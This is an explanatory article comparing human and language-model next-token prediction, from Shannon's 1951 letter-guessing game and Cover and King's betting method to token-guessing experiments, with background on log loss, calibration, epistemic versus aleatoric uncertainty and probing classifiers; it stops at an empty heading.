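# What human prediction experiments reveal about knowledge and uncertainty in pretrained language models

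## Predicting text, knowing and guessing: the measures used

A language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a passage and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. A chatbot produces its reply by picking one piece after another based on these probabilities. People can also predict text. In 1951, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published an experiment in which people guessed English text letter by letter, and he used their guesses to estimate how predictable English is. Later experimenters gave people and language models the same passages to predict.

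Such experiments raise two questions. The first is whether people or models predict text more accurately, and where each goes wrong. A person who hesitates over the next word can often tell whether they have forgotten a fact or the sentence could simply continue in several ways. A model outputs a list of probabilities, which can look the same in both cases, so the second question is whether anything inside the model differs between them.

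### From text to probabilities

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward step then processes each position separately. Each step adds its result to the vector already at that position. The vector at a given position and layer is called a hidden state. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon, an open model with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Attention can't use later positions, so only the hidden state at the last position can draw on the whole text so far, and the model predicts the next token from that position.

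To get that prediction, the model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This yields one raw score per token, its logit. A function named softmax then turns logits into probabilities: it raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come out at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the whole step in one line:

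p(next token | text so far) = softmax(W · LN(h))

Here h is the final hidden state, LN rescales it, and W is the matrix. The probability of a longer passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024).

The numbers in W and in the layers come from training. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text, and at every position an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to give the token that came next a higher probability. Nobody marks which statements in the text are true. The result is a pretrained model, or base model, which only continues text, so it may well follow a quiz question with another quiz question rather than an answer. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on sample dialogues and people's ratings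 of its replies, among other things, so that it produces replies people approve of. Its probabilities may then no longer estimate how ordinary text continues, so a comparison with human predictors should use a pretrained model where possible.

### Scoring a prediction

Suppose "She asked for a cup of" is followed by "tea" half the time, "coffee" a quarter of the time and "water" a quarter of the time. How good is a predictor that gives different probabilities?

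The usual score is log loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually came next, averaged over many cases. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A word that had a probability of one half costs 1 bit, a word at one quarter costs 2 bits, and a word at one thousandth costs about 10. Pretraining minimises exactly this average. (Many papers use natural logarithms and report nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.)

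Perplexity is the same score in another form, 2 raised to the log loss in bits. It gives the number of equally likely options that would be as hard to predict, so lower is better. Top-1 accuracy ignores the probabilities and counts how often the predictor's single best guess is right. Here are four predictors of the cup:

| Probabilities for tea, coffee, water | Log loss (bits) | Perplexity | Top-1 accuracy |
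|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% (the truth) | 1.50 | 2.8 | 50% |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.58 | 3.0 | 33%, breaking the tie at random |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 1.75 | 3.4 | 25% |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 2.24 | 4.7 | 50% |

The predictor in the last row ranks the most likely word first, so its top-1 accuracy is as high as possible. But its log loss is worse than that of a predictor that spreads the probabilities evenly, because half the time the word is coffee or water, and for each of these its loss is more than 4 bits. Top-1 accuracy and log loss can therefore rank the same two predictors in opposite orders, which matters when comparing a person who gives a single guess with a model that gives a full distribution.

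Loss also depends on whether it is measured per letter, per word or per token. Models with different vocabularies divide text into different tokens, so their perplexities are comparable only after conversion to a common unit.

### Why the truth has the lowest loss

The best predictor in the table still loses 1.5 bits per word. That figure is the entropy of the true distribution, the average number of bits needed to say which outcome occurred: half the time 1 bit, half the time 2. No predictor can average less. To see why, write p for the true probabilities and q for the predictor's, and split the expected log loss in two:

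−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log (p/q)

The left side is the expected log loss of q. The right side is the entropy of p plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q from p. The entropy does not depend on the predictor. The divergence is never negative, because ln x is at most x − 1, so the average of ln(q/p) with weights p is at most Σ q − Σ p, which is zero when both sum to 1. The divergence is zero only when q equals p. In the table it is 0.25 bits for the predictor that favours coffee and 0.74 bits for the overconfident one.

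The same argument applies to a person who does not know the true probabilities. If p stands for the person's own beliefs instead, the loss they expect is lowest only when they report exactly those beliefs. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Because log loss has it, paying people by log loss is a sensible way to learn what they really think.

The divergence is the part of the loss that a predictor could avoid by improving, and the entropy is the part that it could not. On real text only their sum can be observed, because each passage has one continuation and nobody knows the true probabilities behind it. A loss of 3 bits per token could come from a perfect predictor of text that is hard to predict, or from a poor predictor of easy text. In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by building artificial worlds. They wrote the rules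 that generate each outcome, such as whether a company will default on its debts, and then hid some of the deciding facts from the model. Because they knew the rules, which nobody does for natural text, they could compute the exact probability of each outcome and measure the divergence directly.

### Calibration

A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. For example, a forecaster who gives each of 200 events a 70% chance is calibrated at that level if about 140 of them happen, and overconfident if only 110 do.

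A calibrated predictor can still be poorly informed. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. One forecaster says 30% every morning. Another says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, and is never wrong. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has an average log loss of 0.88 bits a day and the second has none. Dai and colleagues point out that always stating the overall rate is calibrated, however much information about the individual case it ignores. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, define calibration so that a predictor may group many different inputs together, as long as the probability it gives is the true average for the group. Calibration therefore tells us how far to trust a stated 70% on average, but not whether a better-informed predictor would have said 99%.

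### The coin and the forgotten lake

Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so more learning could remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even then, because several outcomes really are possible. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference with a Swedish lake in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", few continuations are plausible, so a model's uncertainty is mostly epistemic. After "Vänern is", the sentence can continue in many ways, and even a larger model with more training would have to spread its probabilities across them. Most places in a text have some of both kinds of uncertainty. Even the longer sentence could continue with "Sweden" or "Scandinavia".

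In terms of the split above, *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (Bakman, Kang and colleagues, 2025) equates the aleatoric uncertainty about a token with the entropy of the true distribution, and the epistemic uncertainty with the model's divergence from that distribution. Epistemic uncertainty in this sense includes facts that never occurred in the training text, as well as whatever the model failed to retain or has no capacity to represent.

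Suppose a predictor has to complete two sentences. The first reports the toss of a fair coin, and the missing word is "heads" or "tails". The second is "The largest lake in Sweden is", and the predictor has narrowed the answer to Vänern, which is correct, or Vättern, and finds them equally plausible. In both cases the honest output is 50/50, which has an entropy of 1 bit, and the loss is 1 bit whichever word appears. For the coin, the true distribution also has an entropy of 1 bit, and the predictor's divergence from it is zero. For the lake, the true distribution has no entropy, so the whole loss is divergence. Study could remove the predictor's uncertainty about the lake but not about the coin.

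Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Illusion of Certainty* that no calculation on the two probabilities can recover the difference. For any output distribution over K answers, the true distribution might be identical, in which case the divergence is zero. Or the true distribution might give probability 1 to the answer with the lowest output probability. That output probability is at most 1/K, so the divergence is at least log K, which is 1 bit for two answers. The output is the same in both cases, so anything computed from it is also the same.

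Calibration can't distinguish chance from missing knowledge. For a thousand coin tosses and a thousand facts that a predictor has half forgotten in the same way, 50% is the right frequency in both groups. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the medical example of a model that predicts a 50% chance that a bone on an X-ray needs a cast. The scan may be ambiguous to everyone, or it may show a clear case that the model can't read.

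A second draw does separate the two cases. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) compares a fair coin with a coin that always lands the same way, when the forecaster doesn't know which way. The forecasts for one toss are identical. For two tosses, each of the four sequences has a probability of one quarter with the fair coin, while with the fixed coin heads-heads and tails-tails each have a probability of one half and the mixed sequences have zero. Johnson and colleagues turned this into a training method. They show a model one answer to a question while it predicts another, independent answer, and measure how much seeing the first changes the prediction. If the model already has the right distribution, it doesn't predict any better after seeing the first answer. The method needs two independent answers to each question, but ordinary text seldom contains two independent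 continuations of the same passage.

The confusion matters in practice because many methods for catching a model's errors treat a spread-out output as a sign of ignorance. In tests with Gemma-3-12b-Instruct, *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that correct answers received higher uncertainty scores when a question had several valid answers, and that these scores overlapped more with those of wrong answers. Tomov and colleagues found that the methods they tested did little better than chance on such questions.

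Two papers question the distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which learning can reduce, and irreducible uncertainty. In *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) point out that someone with full knowledge of a coin's physical state could predict the toss better than chance, so the uncertainty about it would be epistemic. They argue that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on what one is allowed to find out. This seems right, so the distinction needs a rule about what one may find out. For text prediction, the natural choice is to hold the passage so far constant and ask what uncertainty further learning could remove. Under this rule, the uncertainty about a coin toss in a story is irreducible, even though the story's author knows how the coin landed. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026)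 argues that two categories are too crude for language models because they mix up noise in the input with defects in what the model has learned to represent. An engineer who wants to repair a model may well need finer categories, but two are enough for the coin and lake examples.

### What a probe can show

A model's output for two answers is a single number, because the two probabilities sum to one. The hidden states that produce it contain thousands of numbers, and very different hidden states can produce the same 50/50 split. They could therefore encode a distinction that doesn't appear in the output.

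Researchers use a probe, a small classifier, to look for information about some property in a model's hidden states. They run the model on texts for which they know the property and record the hidden state at some layer. Then they train the probe on these records, leaving the model unchanged, and test it on texts not used in training. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold.

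If the probe succeeds, the hidden states contain information about the property in a form the probe can extract. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews how people have overinterpreted such results. A flexible probe may memorise its training examples. One check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success is weak evidence about the model. Linear probes usually pass this check better than more complex ones. Another check is to train the probe on a network with random weights, because probes can extract a surprising amount of information even from that.

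A harder problem is that the model may not use what the probe finds. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on data where a property never varied, which made it useless for the task. Probes could still learn to read the property from the models' hidden states. Showing that a model uses a piece of information requires changing that information inside the model and checking whether the output changes.

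Using a probe to distinguish the coin case from the lake case requires two further precautions. First, the model's outputs in the two cases must have about the same entropy. Otherwise the probe can succeed by detecting how unsure the model is, which the output already shows. Second, the probe must not simply learn to tell sentences about coins from sentences about lakes, regardless of what the model knows. One way to check is to train the probe on one kind of text and test it on another. Ahdritz and colleagues, who wrote the Vänern sentences, trained on Wikipedia articles and tested on computer code, among other things.

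## Guessing the next letter: Shannon's experiment and its successors

People can say which letter they expect next in a sentence, but they can't write down a reliable probability for every letter, so researchers can't compute their log loss as they would a model's. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon got around this by counting guesses. He wanted to know the entropy of English, and used people because anyone who speaks a language knows a great deal about its statistics without having studied them.

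### Two guessing games

In the simpler game, the player sees the text so far and guesses the next letter. If the guess is wrong, the experimenter reveals the right letter and the player moves on. Shannon reduced the text to 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space, so blind guessing would succeed about once in 27 tries. On a passage of 129 symbols that begins "The room was not very light", his player got 89 right, or 69%.

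The player missed the first three letters of "room", all of "not", the V of "very" and the opening letters of "small" and "oblong", but usually guessed the rest of a word once it was under way. Shannon noted that errors come most often at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the thought can branch. *The predictability of letters in written english* (2007) found that a letter deep inside a word has on average a fourth or a fifth of the entropy of the first letter.

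Shannon wrote down a dash for each correct guess and the actual letter for each miss. He argued that this record contains the same information as the full passage, even though dashes replace most of the letters. He imagined an identical twin of the player, who would always make the same guess when given the same text. The twin could rebuild the passage from the record, because at each dash the twin's own guess must be the right letter, and everywhere else the record supplies the letter.

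In the other game, the player keeps guessing until they find the right letter, and the experimenter records the number of guesses. On a passage of 102 symbols, the player needed one guess 79 times, two guesses 8 times, three guesses 3 times, and four and five guesses twice each. The remaining eight symbols took between 6 and 17 guesses. The twin can rebuild this passage too, because where the record has a 5, the twin's fifth guess is the right letter. Shannon had turned English into a list of numbers, most of them 1s, with exactly the same entropy as the original text.

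### From guess counts to entropy

Write q₁ for the share of letters that the player finds on the first guess, q₂ for the share found on the second, and so on. Shannon proved that

Σ i (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ entropy per letter ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

The two sides differ because different kinds of text can produce the same counts. Suppose a player finds 75% of letters on the first guess and 25% on the second. Every letter might be a choice between two candidates with probabilities of 75% and 25%, which makes the entropy 0.81 bits, as the right-hand formula gives. Or half the letters might be certain and the other half coin tosses, which makes it 0.5 bits, as the left-hand formula gives.

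The upper bound follows from the twin argument. The list of numbers has the same entropy as the text, and the formula computes that entropy from how often each number occurs, ignoring their order. The order contains patterns, such as runs of 1s inside words, that would make the numbers easier to predict, so ignoring it can only raise the estimate, however bad the player is. For the 102 symbols, the first guesses contribute 0.77 × 0.37 = 0.29 bits and the second guesses 0.08 × 3.67 = 0.29 bits. The other fifteen letters contribute 0.85 bits, more than the first and second guesses combined, and the total is 1.42 bits per letter.

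For the lower bound, Shannon looked for the least uncertain mixture of situations that could have produced the counts. He cut each ranked list of probabilities into flat blocks, in each of which the first i candidates are equally likely. Knowing which block a letter came from can only reduce the uncertainty about it, so the average entropy of the blocks is at most the true entropy. The formula needs counts that fall steadily, and the late ones here don't. Shannon evened out such sparse counts in his larger experiment, and the same can be done here by spreading the 12 letters that took more than three guesses evenly over guesses 4 to 17:

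| Equally likely candidates | Letters out of 102 | Bits per letter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 1.58 |
| 17 | 14.6 | 4.09 |

The 71 is the 79 first guesses minus the 8 second guesses, and the other rows follow in the same way. The average is 0.78 bits. The same smoothing raises the upper bound from 1.42 to 1.53, so the treatment of a dozen hard letters changes the bound's first decimal place.

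The lower bound, unlike the upper bound, assumes an ideal player who guesses letters in order of their true probabilities. A worse player needs more guesses, which raises the calculated bound, possibly above the true entropy. Shannon knew this, but his rough calculations suggested that the bound was loose enough to make up for human mistakes.

For his main experiment, Shannon took 100 samples of 15 letters from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone. He also ran a similar test in which the player already knew 100 letters. The player could consult letter-frequency tables and a dictionary. According to *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019), the only player was Shannon's wife.

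| Letters already known | Right on first guess | Lower bound (bits) | Upper bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 36% | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 14 | 60% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 80% | 0.6 | 1.3 |

Shannon calculated the row for no known letters from frequency tables. If all 27 symbols were equally likely, the entropy would be 4.76 bits, so 100 letters of context remove roughly three quarters of the uncertainty or more.

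To narrow down where the entropy of English lies between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, Mahoney, in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, had a text-compression program play the game. The program outputs probabilities, so he could compute its log loss directly and see where it fell between the bounds calculated from its guesses. On the full text of Hardy's *Far from the Madding Crowd*, the bounds were 1.42 and 2.45 and the log loss was 2.06, about 63% of the way up. After only the first 10,000 characters, it had been 91% of the way up. A better predictor varies more in its confidence, since it is nearly certain inside words and unsure where they begin, and the upper bound ignores that variation. Mahoney concluded that English has an entropy of at most 1.1 bits per letter. However, his program saw only five letters of context, so the result may not apply to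 human readers.

### Betting on every letter

The number of guesses doesn't measure how sure the player was. Guessing U after Q and guessing the first letter of a sentence by luck are each recorded as one guess. In 1978 Cover and King published a method that measures the player's confidence by having people bet on the next letter.

The bettor divides their capital among all 27 symbols, and the bank pays 27 times the stake on the right one. If they put a fraction b of their money on the letter that comes next, their capital is multiplied by 27b. As Tune (2013), in *Information Theory*, sets out, the estimate after n letters is

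log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂(final capital ÷ starting capital)

Substituting 27b for each step leaves the average of −log₂ b, which is the bettor's log loss. Capital grows fastest in the long run when the bettor bets in proportion to their real beliefs, for the same reason that log loss rewards honest probabilities. A bettor who achieves 1.34 bits per letter, the figure Tune gives for the Jefferson biography, multiplies their play money by about 10⁷⁷ in 75 letters.

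In Cover and King's first experiment, twelve people bet on up to 75 characters from the Jefferson biography, and their results ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits per letter. In the second, two people bet on a longer passage from a popular psychology book and reached 1.26 and 1.30. The best bettors, scored by a method that credits them for their confidence, were close to Shannon's upper bound and well above the middle of his range. Teahan and Cleary (1996), in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*, quote 1.25 as the estimate from the gambling approach.

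Mahoney objects that people bet too much on unlikely events, so their bets make them appear more uncertain than they are. Betting is also exhausting. When Ren and colleagues tried it online, most participants gave up before finishing, and the researchers went back to counting guesses.

### A crowd of guessers

Other repetitions of Shannon's game had produced higher estimates than his. Ren and colleagues list two people who scored 1.63 and 1.67 bits with 100 letters of context, and eight who scored between 1.62 and 3.00 bits with 32 letters. All these studies were small, so Ren and colleagues recruited 683 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and collected 172,954 predictions on 225 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*.

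The share of correct first guesses rose from under 20% with no context to nearly 80% at 100 characters, close to what Shannon had found. The lowest upper bound they measured directly was 1.41 bits, at the 70th character. Strictly, entropy is the limit as context grows indefinitely, so they also fitted the curve A·n^(β−1) + h, where n is the position in the text and h is the value the bound approaches. The fit gave an h of 1.39 with all sessions and 1.22, their final estimate, with only the thousand best.

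They also used the data to check Shannon's sample size. Estimates from random samples of 100 sessions averaged 1.34, compared with 1.41 for a thousand sessions, and usually fell between 1.12 and 1.47. A small sample misses many of the rare letters that take a dozen guesses, and those letters add a lot of entropy. Shannon had 100 observations at each context length, so his 1.3 is probably a little low as an upper bound for his player.

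The 1.22 figure depends on which sessions one keeps, and a repetition in Ukrainian shows how much that can matter. In *Entropy of Ukrainian*, Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) collected guesses from 184 volunteers and removed a few suspiciously good sessions. The upper bound was 1.83 bits with all the remaining sessions, 1.38 with the best half, 1.20 with the best 35% (the figure they report) and 0.33 with the best tenth, which is implausibly low. At some point, stricter selection favours luck, easy sentences and people who looked up the answer, which some volunteers said was possible, over skilled players, but there is no obvious place to set the cutoff.

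### The language or the guesser?

Cover and King's twelve bettors predicted text from the same biography, so the entropy part of their log loss was the same for all of them. The difference between 1.29 and 1.90 therefore reflects skill, with some luck because the passage was so short.

Estimates of the entropy of English should use the best predictor available, human or not, because every predictor gives an upper bound and the best one gives the tightest. Dropping inattentive players is legitimate for such estimates, but researchers measuring how well people predict should keep them, or at least say which people they mean. Ren and colleagues' 1.41 is the better figure for an ordinary online worker, even though 1.22 may be the better estimate for English.

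"The entropy of English" is a loose expression, because the value depends on the kind of text. Shannon's players did worse on newspapers, scientific writing and poetry than on ordinary literary prose. Ren and colleagues also say that their data don't rule out the entropy falling toward zero as the context grows.

### Language models on the same scale

A language model can play the twin. Two copies of the same model assign the same probabilities, so one copy can encode a text as a short string of bits and the other can decode it, and the ideal length of that string is the model's total log loss. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, used this to test 80 base models on text from July 2026, chosen to be new so that the models were unlikely to have trained on it. They report the compressed size as a percentage of the original. A byte has 8 bits, so 9.17% means 0.73 bits per byte, and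 in plain English text a byte is nearly always one character. Here are the strongest model in their main comparison and the smallest one, in bits per byte:

| Model | Fiction | News | Encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | 1.04 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

Even the half-billion-parameter model scores below every human upper bound for English reported above. But the models had a large advantage in context. They could read up to 3,584 tokens, roughly 16,000 characters, while Shannon's player had 100 letters. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found that the models they tested fell within Shannon's bounds when given 100 characters of context. On ordinary web text, the models' loss kept falling slowly as the context grew to about 10,000 characters.

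The alphabets differ too. Ordinary text has capitals, digits and punctuation, which a model has to predict but can also use to predict what follows. *LLMZip* (2023) removes this difference by using Shannon's 27 symbols. LLaMA-7B, now an old model, reached 0.71 bits per character on Wikipedia text it had probably seen in training and 0.85 on a new book. The smaller alphabet evidently doesn't explain why people score above 1.2 bits.

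The Ukrainian study comes closest to a fair comparison, because Lavreniuk and colleagues gave pretrained models the same sentences and the same short context as their volunteers. The sentences came from articles newer than the models' training data. Gemma-3 27B scored 0.72 bits per character and the 1B version 0.98, against 1.20 for the best 35% of human sessions. Part of the gap comes from measurement, since the human figure is an upper bound calculated from guess counts, while the models' figures are exact log losses. The models also saw the original capitals and punctuation. Scoring the models by guess counts as well would remove the first difference.

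Lavreniuk and colleagues suspect that the models have overfitted to news, because their results approach the human lower bound of 0.60. This inference looks weak. The bound would hold for an ideal player, and a very good predictor should approach the true entropy, which may be close to the bound. Their formula for the lower bound also gives smaller values than Shannon's. The more natural reading is that the models predict these sentences better than the volunteers do, though the experiment can't show by how much.

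### From letters to tokens

Model developers usually report perplexity per token. A passage costs the same total number of bits in letters as in tokens, so bits per letter times letters per token gives bits per token, and 2 raised to that number is the perplexity. At 4.5 characters per token:

| Estimate | Bits per letter | Perplexity per token |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon's lower bound | 0.6 | 6.5 |
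| Shannon's upper bound | 1.3 | 58 |
| Ren and colleagues, best sessions | 1.22 | 45 |
| Cover and King, weakest of twelve bettors | 1.90 | 375 |
| Gemma-4-31B on fiction | 0.73 | 10 |

Shannon's range thus becomes a perplexity of roughly 7 to 60. Because the conversion is exponential, small errors in its inputs produce large errors in perplexity. Scheibner and colleagues found between 3.6 and 4.8 characters per token, depending on the text and the model. Shannon's upper bound corresponds to a perplexity of 37 at 4 characters per token and 76 at 4.8. The converted human figures also leave out capitals and punctuation, which take up tokens of their own in ordinary text.

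This explains how very different models can all seem to match Shannon's estimate. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) measured 2.56 nats per token for Llama-3.3-70B on stories from Reddit, a perplexity of about 13, and call this consistent with his estimate of one bit per letter. It is, but GPT-Neo-125M, a model several hundred times smaller, also falls within the range, with a perplexity of 29 on a broad collection of text. A range of 7 to 60 is too wide to show whether Shannon's player would beat that small model. To find out, people have to predict tokens themselves, as they did in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022).

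## Guessing the next token: people against language models

Shlegeris and colleagues ran two online games with passages from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The first measured players' top-1 accuracy at guessing the next token. In the second, players compared pairs of tokens, and the researchers used their answers to estimate a human perplexity. They did most of the work at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, and first reported it on the forum LessWrong in 2022, in *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*. The 2024 journal version added checks that reviewers had requested, which weakened the claim about the smallest models.

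### Naming the next token

In the first game, the player reads the start of a web page and enters the token they think is most likely to come next. The website then shows the right token, and the player guesses the one after it. The website accepts only tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000. Players could not enter line breaks and other invisible tokens, so the researchers excluded those cases, which made up 6.3% of the total.

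Sixty people took part for $30 an hour. Some were staff and advisers of the laboratory, and the rest were members of a Facebook group. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. The 38 players who made at least 50 guesses averaged 30%. GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, got 56% on the same text. The forum post had reported 49% for GPT-3, still far above the players. Even GPT-Neo-125M, more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3, scored higher than every player.

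Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, which took them roughly five hours. They scored 26%, 26%, 27%, 28%, 31%, 31% and 32%, no better than the other players, and the researchers conclude that people don't improve quickly with practice. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because each figure is an average over all of a player's guesses. A test for learning would compare each player's early guesses with their late ones.

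The game also gives no credit for near misses. A commenter on the forum guessed "deserved" where the text had "earned", and "drive" where it had "dedication", which shows a good grasp of the sentence. Models are scored the same way, but they have been trained on far more text, from which they can learn which of two synonyms writers tend to choose.

The models may have seen the test pages during training, so Shlegeris and colleagues compared accuracy on text used in training with accuracy on text held back from it. They used the Pile, the collection on which GPT-Neo and GPT-J were trained. GPT-Neo-125M got 48.1% of tokens right on training passages and 48.3% on held-back ones. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, got 57.9% and 58.0%. Memorised pages therefore can't explain a lead of 20 points or more over people.

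Tokenisation is a more serious problem. The vocabulary splits rare words into pieces, so a player who expects the right name still has to guess where its first piece ends. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only tokens that are whole words, 62% of the total, and the gap between people and models shrank considerably. They can't say how much of the change is due to tokenisation, because people may be inclined to guess whole words, and the filter also removes many rare names, on which models have an advantage from their broad training data.

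In the first version of their paper, Shlegeris and colleagues wrote that people were consistently worse than GPT-3 Ada (350 million parameters). The revised abstract replaces Ada with GPT-2 large and GPT-Neo-1.3B. After the revision, Fabien Roger, one of the researchers, wrote on the forum that the original results were slightly overstated, and he backed away from the claim that GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) clearly beats people. The revised discussion still puts people below GPT-2 small, but adds that some people might beat that model, or even GPT-Neo-1.3B, with enough practice. The evidence that models outperform people is solid for models the size of GPT-3 but unsettled for the smallest ones.

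### Predicting whole words

Experiments in which people predict whole words avoid the tokenisation problem. Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, transcribed a 30-minute podcast episode of about 5,100 words. They divided it into six parts and recruited 50 people for each. Participants assigned a later part first listened to the earlier ones. Each participant saw the last ten words, typed a guess for the next one, and then saw the correct word.

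The average participant got 28% right. Someone who answered "the" every time would have got 6%. GPT-2, with up to 1,024 tokens of context, got 36%. Its 8-point lead over the average participant is much smaller than GPT-3's 27-point lead on web pages, though GPT-2 is a weaker model and a spoken story is a different kind of text.

Shlegeris and colleagues cite the 28% as the accuracy of an ensemble of 50 people, but it is the average of the individual scores, so it measures how well one reader can predict. The ensemble's accuracy, meaning how often the group's most common guess was right, follows from other figures that Goldstein and colleagues report. The group's most common guess and GPT-2's top guess were both right for 27.6% of the words. Only the group was right for another 9.2%, and only GPT-2 for another 8.4%, so the group scored 36.8% and GPT-2 scored 36.0%. GPT-2 therefore beats a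 typical person but only ties with 50 people who vote, because voting cancels out individual errors.

The larger the share of the group that guessed a word correctly, the higher the probability GPT-2 tended to give it, with a correlation of 0.79. For 49% of the words, the group's most common guess was also GPT-2's top prediction.

Models might predict web pages better than people partly because they remember earlier text better. *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (2023) compared people with a version of GPT-2 small retrained to predict whole words. People and the model were about equally accurate on the first reading of a passage. On the second reading, people improved a little and the model improved much more. The correlation between their word-by-word accuracies fell from 0.87 on the first reading to 0.24 on the second and 0.05 on the third. Readers remember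 the gist but forget the wording, whereas a model's attention can draw on every earlier token in its context. Web pages repeat names and stock phrases, so some of the models' lead on them probably comes from memory for the page itself.

In one later experiment, however, people predicted the next word more accurately than all nine language models tested, which included Llama 2 and Mistral. For *Humans diverge from language models when predicting spoken language*, Botch and Finn (2024) had 150 people listen to a story and another 150 read it word by word, at the speed of the recording. The story stopped now and then for participants to supply the next word. Their shorter paper from the same year, *Human predictions of spoken language are more accurate and better aligned*, reports a clear lead for listeners, but the lead for readers is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08).

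The design favoured people in several ways. The models saw only the last 100 words, while participants had followed the story from the start. Three of the nine models learned to fill gaps in a text rather than to predict what comes next. The researchers also seem to have scored the most common human answer, which raised the human score by nine points in the podcast experiment. They tested only content words such as nouns and verbs, leaving out names and words like "the" and "of". People may really be better at predicting the content words of a good story than the mixture of names, punctuation and word fragments on a web page. The podcast and story experiments suggest that how far people fall behind, and perhaps whether they do, depends on the text and on how much of it the model can see.

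### Estimating a human perplexity

Training rewards a model for assigning good probabilities to all tokens, not only for a good first guess, so Shlegeris and colleagues also wanted to measure human perplexity. People can't write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, but they can say which of two tokens is more likely and by how much. A screenshot of the second game shows a local news story from Maggie Valley that breaks off after "The marketing director for the". The player must compare "Prairie" and "Hay", one of which comes from the article and the other from GPT-2 small, and answer by picking one of eleven probabilities from 1% to 99%.

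Write h(x) for the probability a person gives to token x, y for the token that really came next, and r(x, y) for the ratio h(x)/h(y). Since all the h(x) add up to 1, dividing by h(y) gives

h(y) = 1 / Σ r(x, y)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, including y itself. The ratios therefore contain everything needed to work out h(y), and each comparison supplies one of them: a player who gives x a chance of 20% against y implies a ratio of 20/80, or 0.25.

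Take a vocabulary of four tokens and the text "She asked for a cup of", which continues with "tea". The numbers are invented:

| Token x | Person's probability | GPT-2 small's probability | Person's answer for x against tea | Ratio r | Weighted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 40% | 50% | not asked | 1 | 1 |
| coffee | 40% | 25% | 50% | 1 | 2 |
| water | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| milk | 10% | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 2.5 |

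The researchers never see the second column. But the ratios add up to 2.5, and 1/2.5 recovers the person's 40% for tea.

With a real vocabulary, this would take 50,000 questions for every token of text. Most of the sum comes from a few likely tokens, so the researchers drew the alternatives at random from GPT-2 small's probabilities, g(x). To correct for likely tokens coming up more often, they multiplied each ratio by g(y)/g(x), which gives the last column of the table. This method is called importance sampling. Over many draws, the average weighted ratio approaches g(y)/h(y).

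If 20 draws match GPT-2 small's probabilities exactly, they contain tea 10 times, coffee 5 times, water 4 times and milk once. The weighted ratios add up to 10 + 10 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 25, so their average is 1.25, which equals 0.5/0.4. The base-2 logarithm of 1.25 is 0.32, so the person's loss on this token is 1.32 bits, 0.32 bits higher than GPT-2 small's loss of 1 bit. Averaging such differences over many passages and adding GPT-2 small's known loss gives the human log loss, from which the perplexity can be calculated.

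Measuring people relative to a model requires fewer questions. If a person's probabilities resemble the model's, every weighted ratio is close to 1, so a few draws are enough.

### Keeping the answers honest

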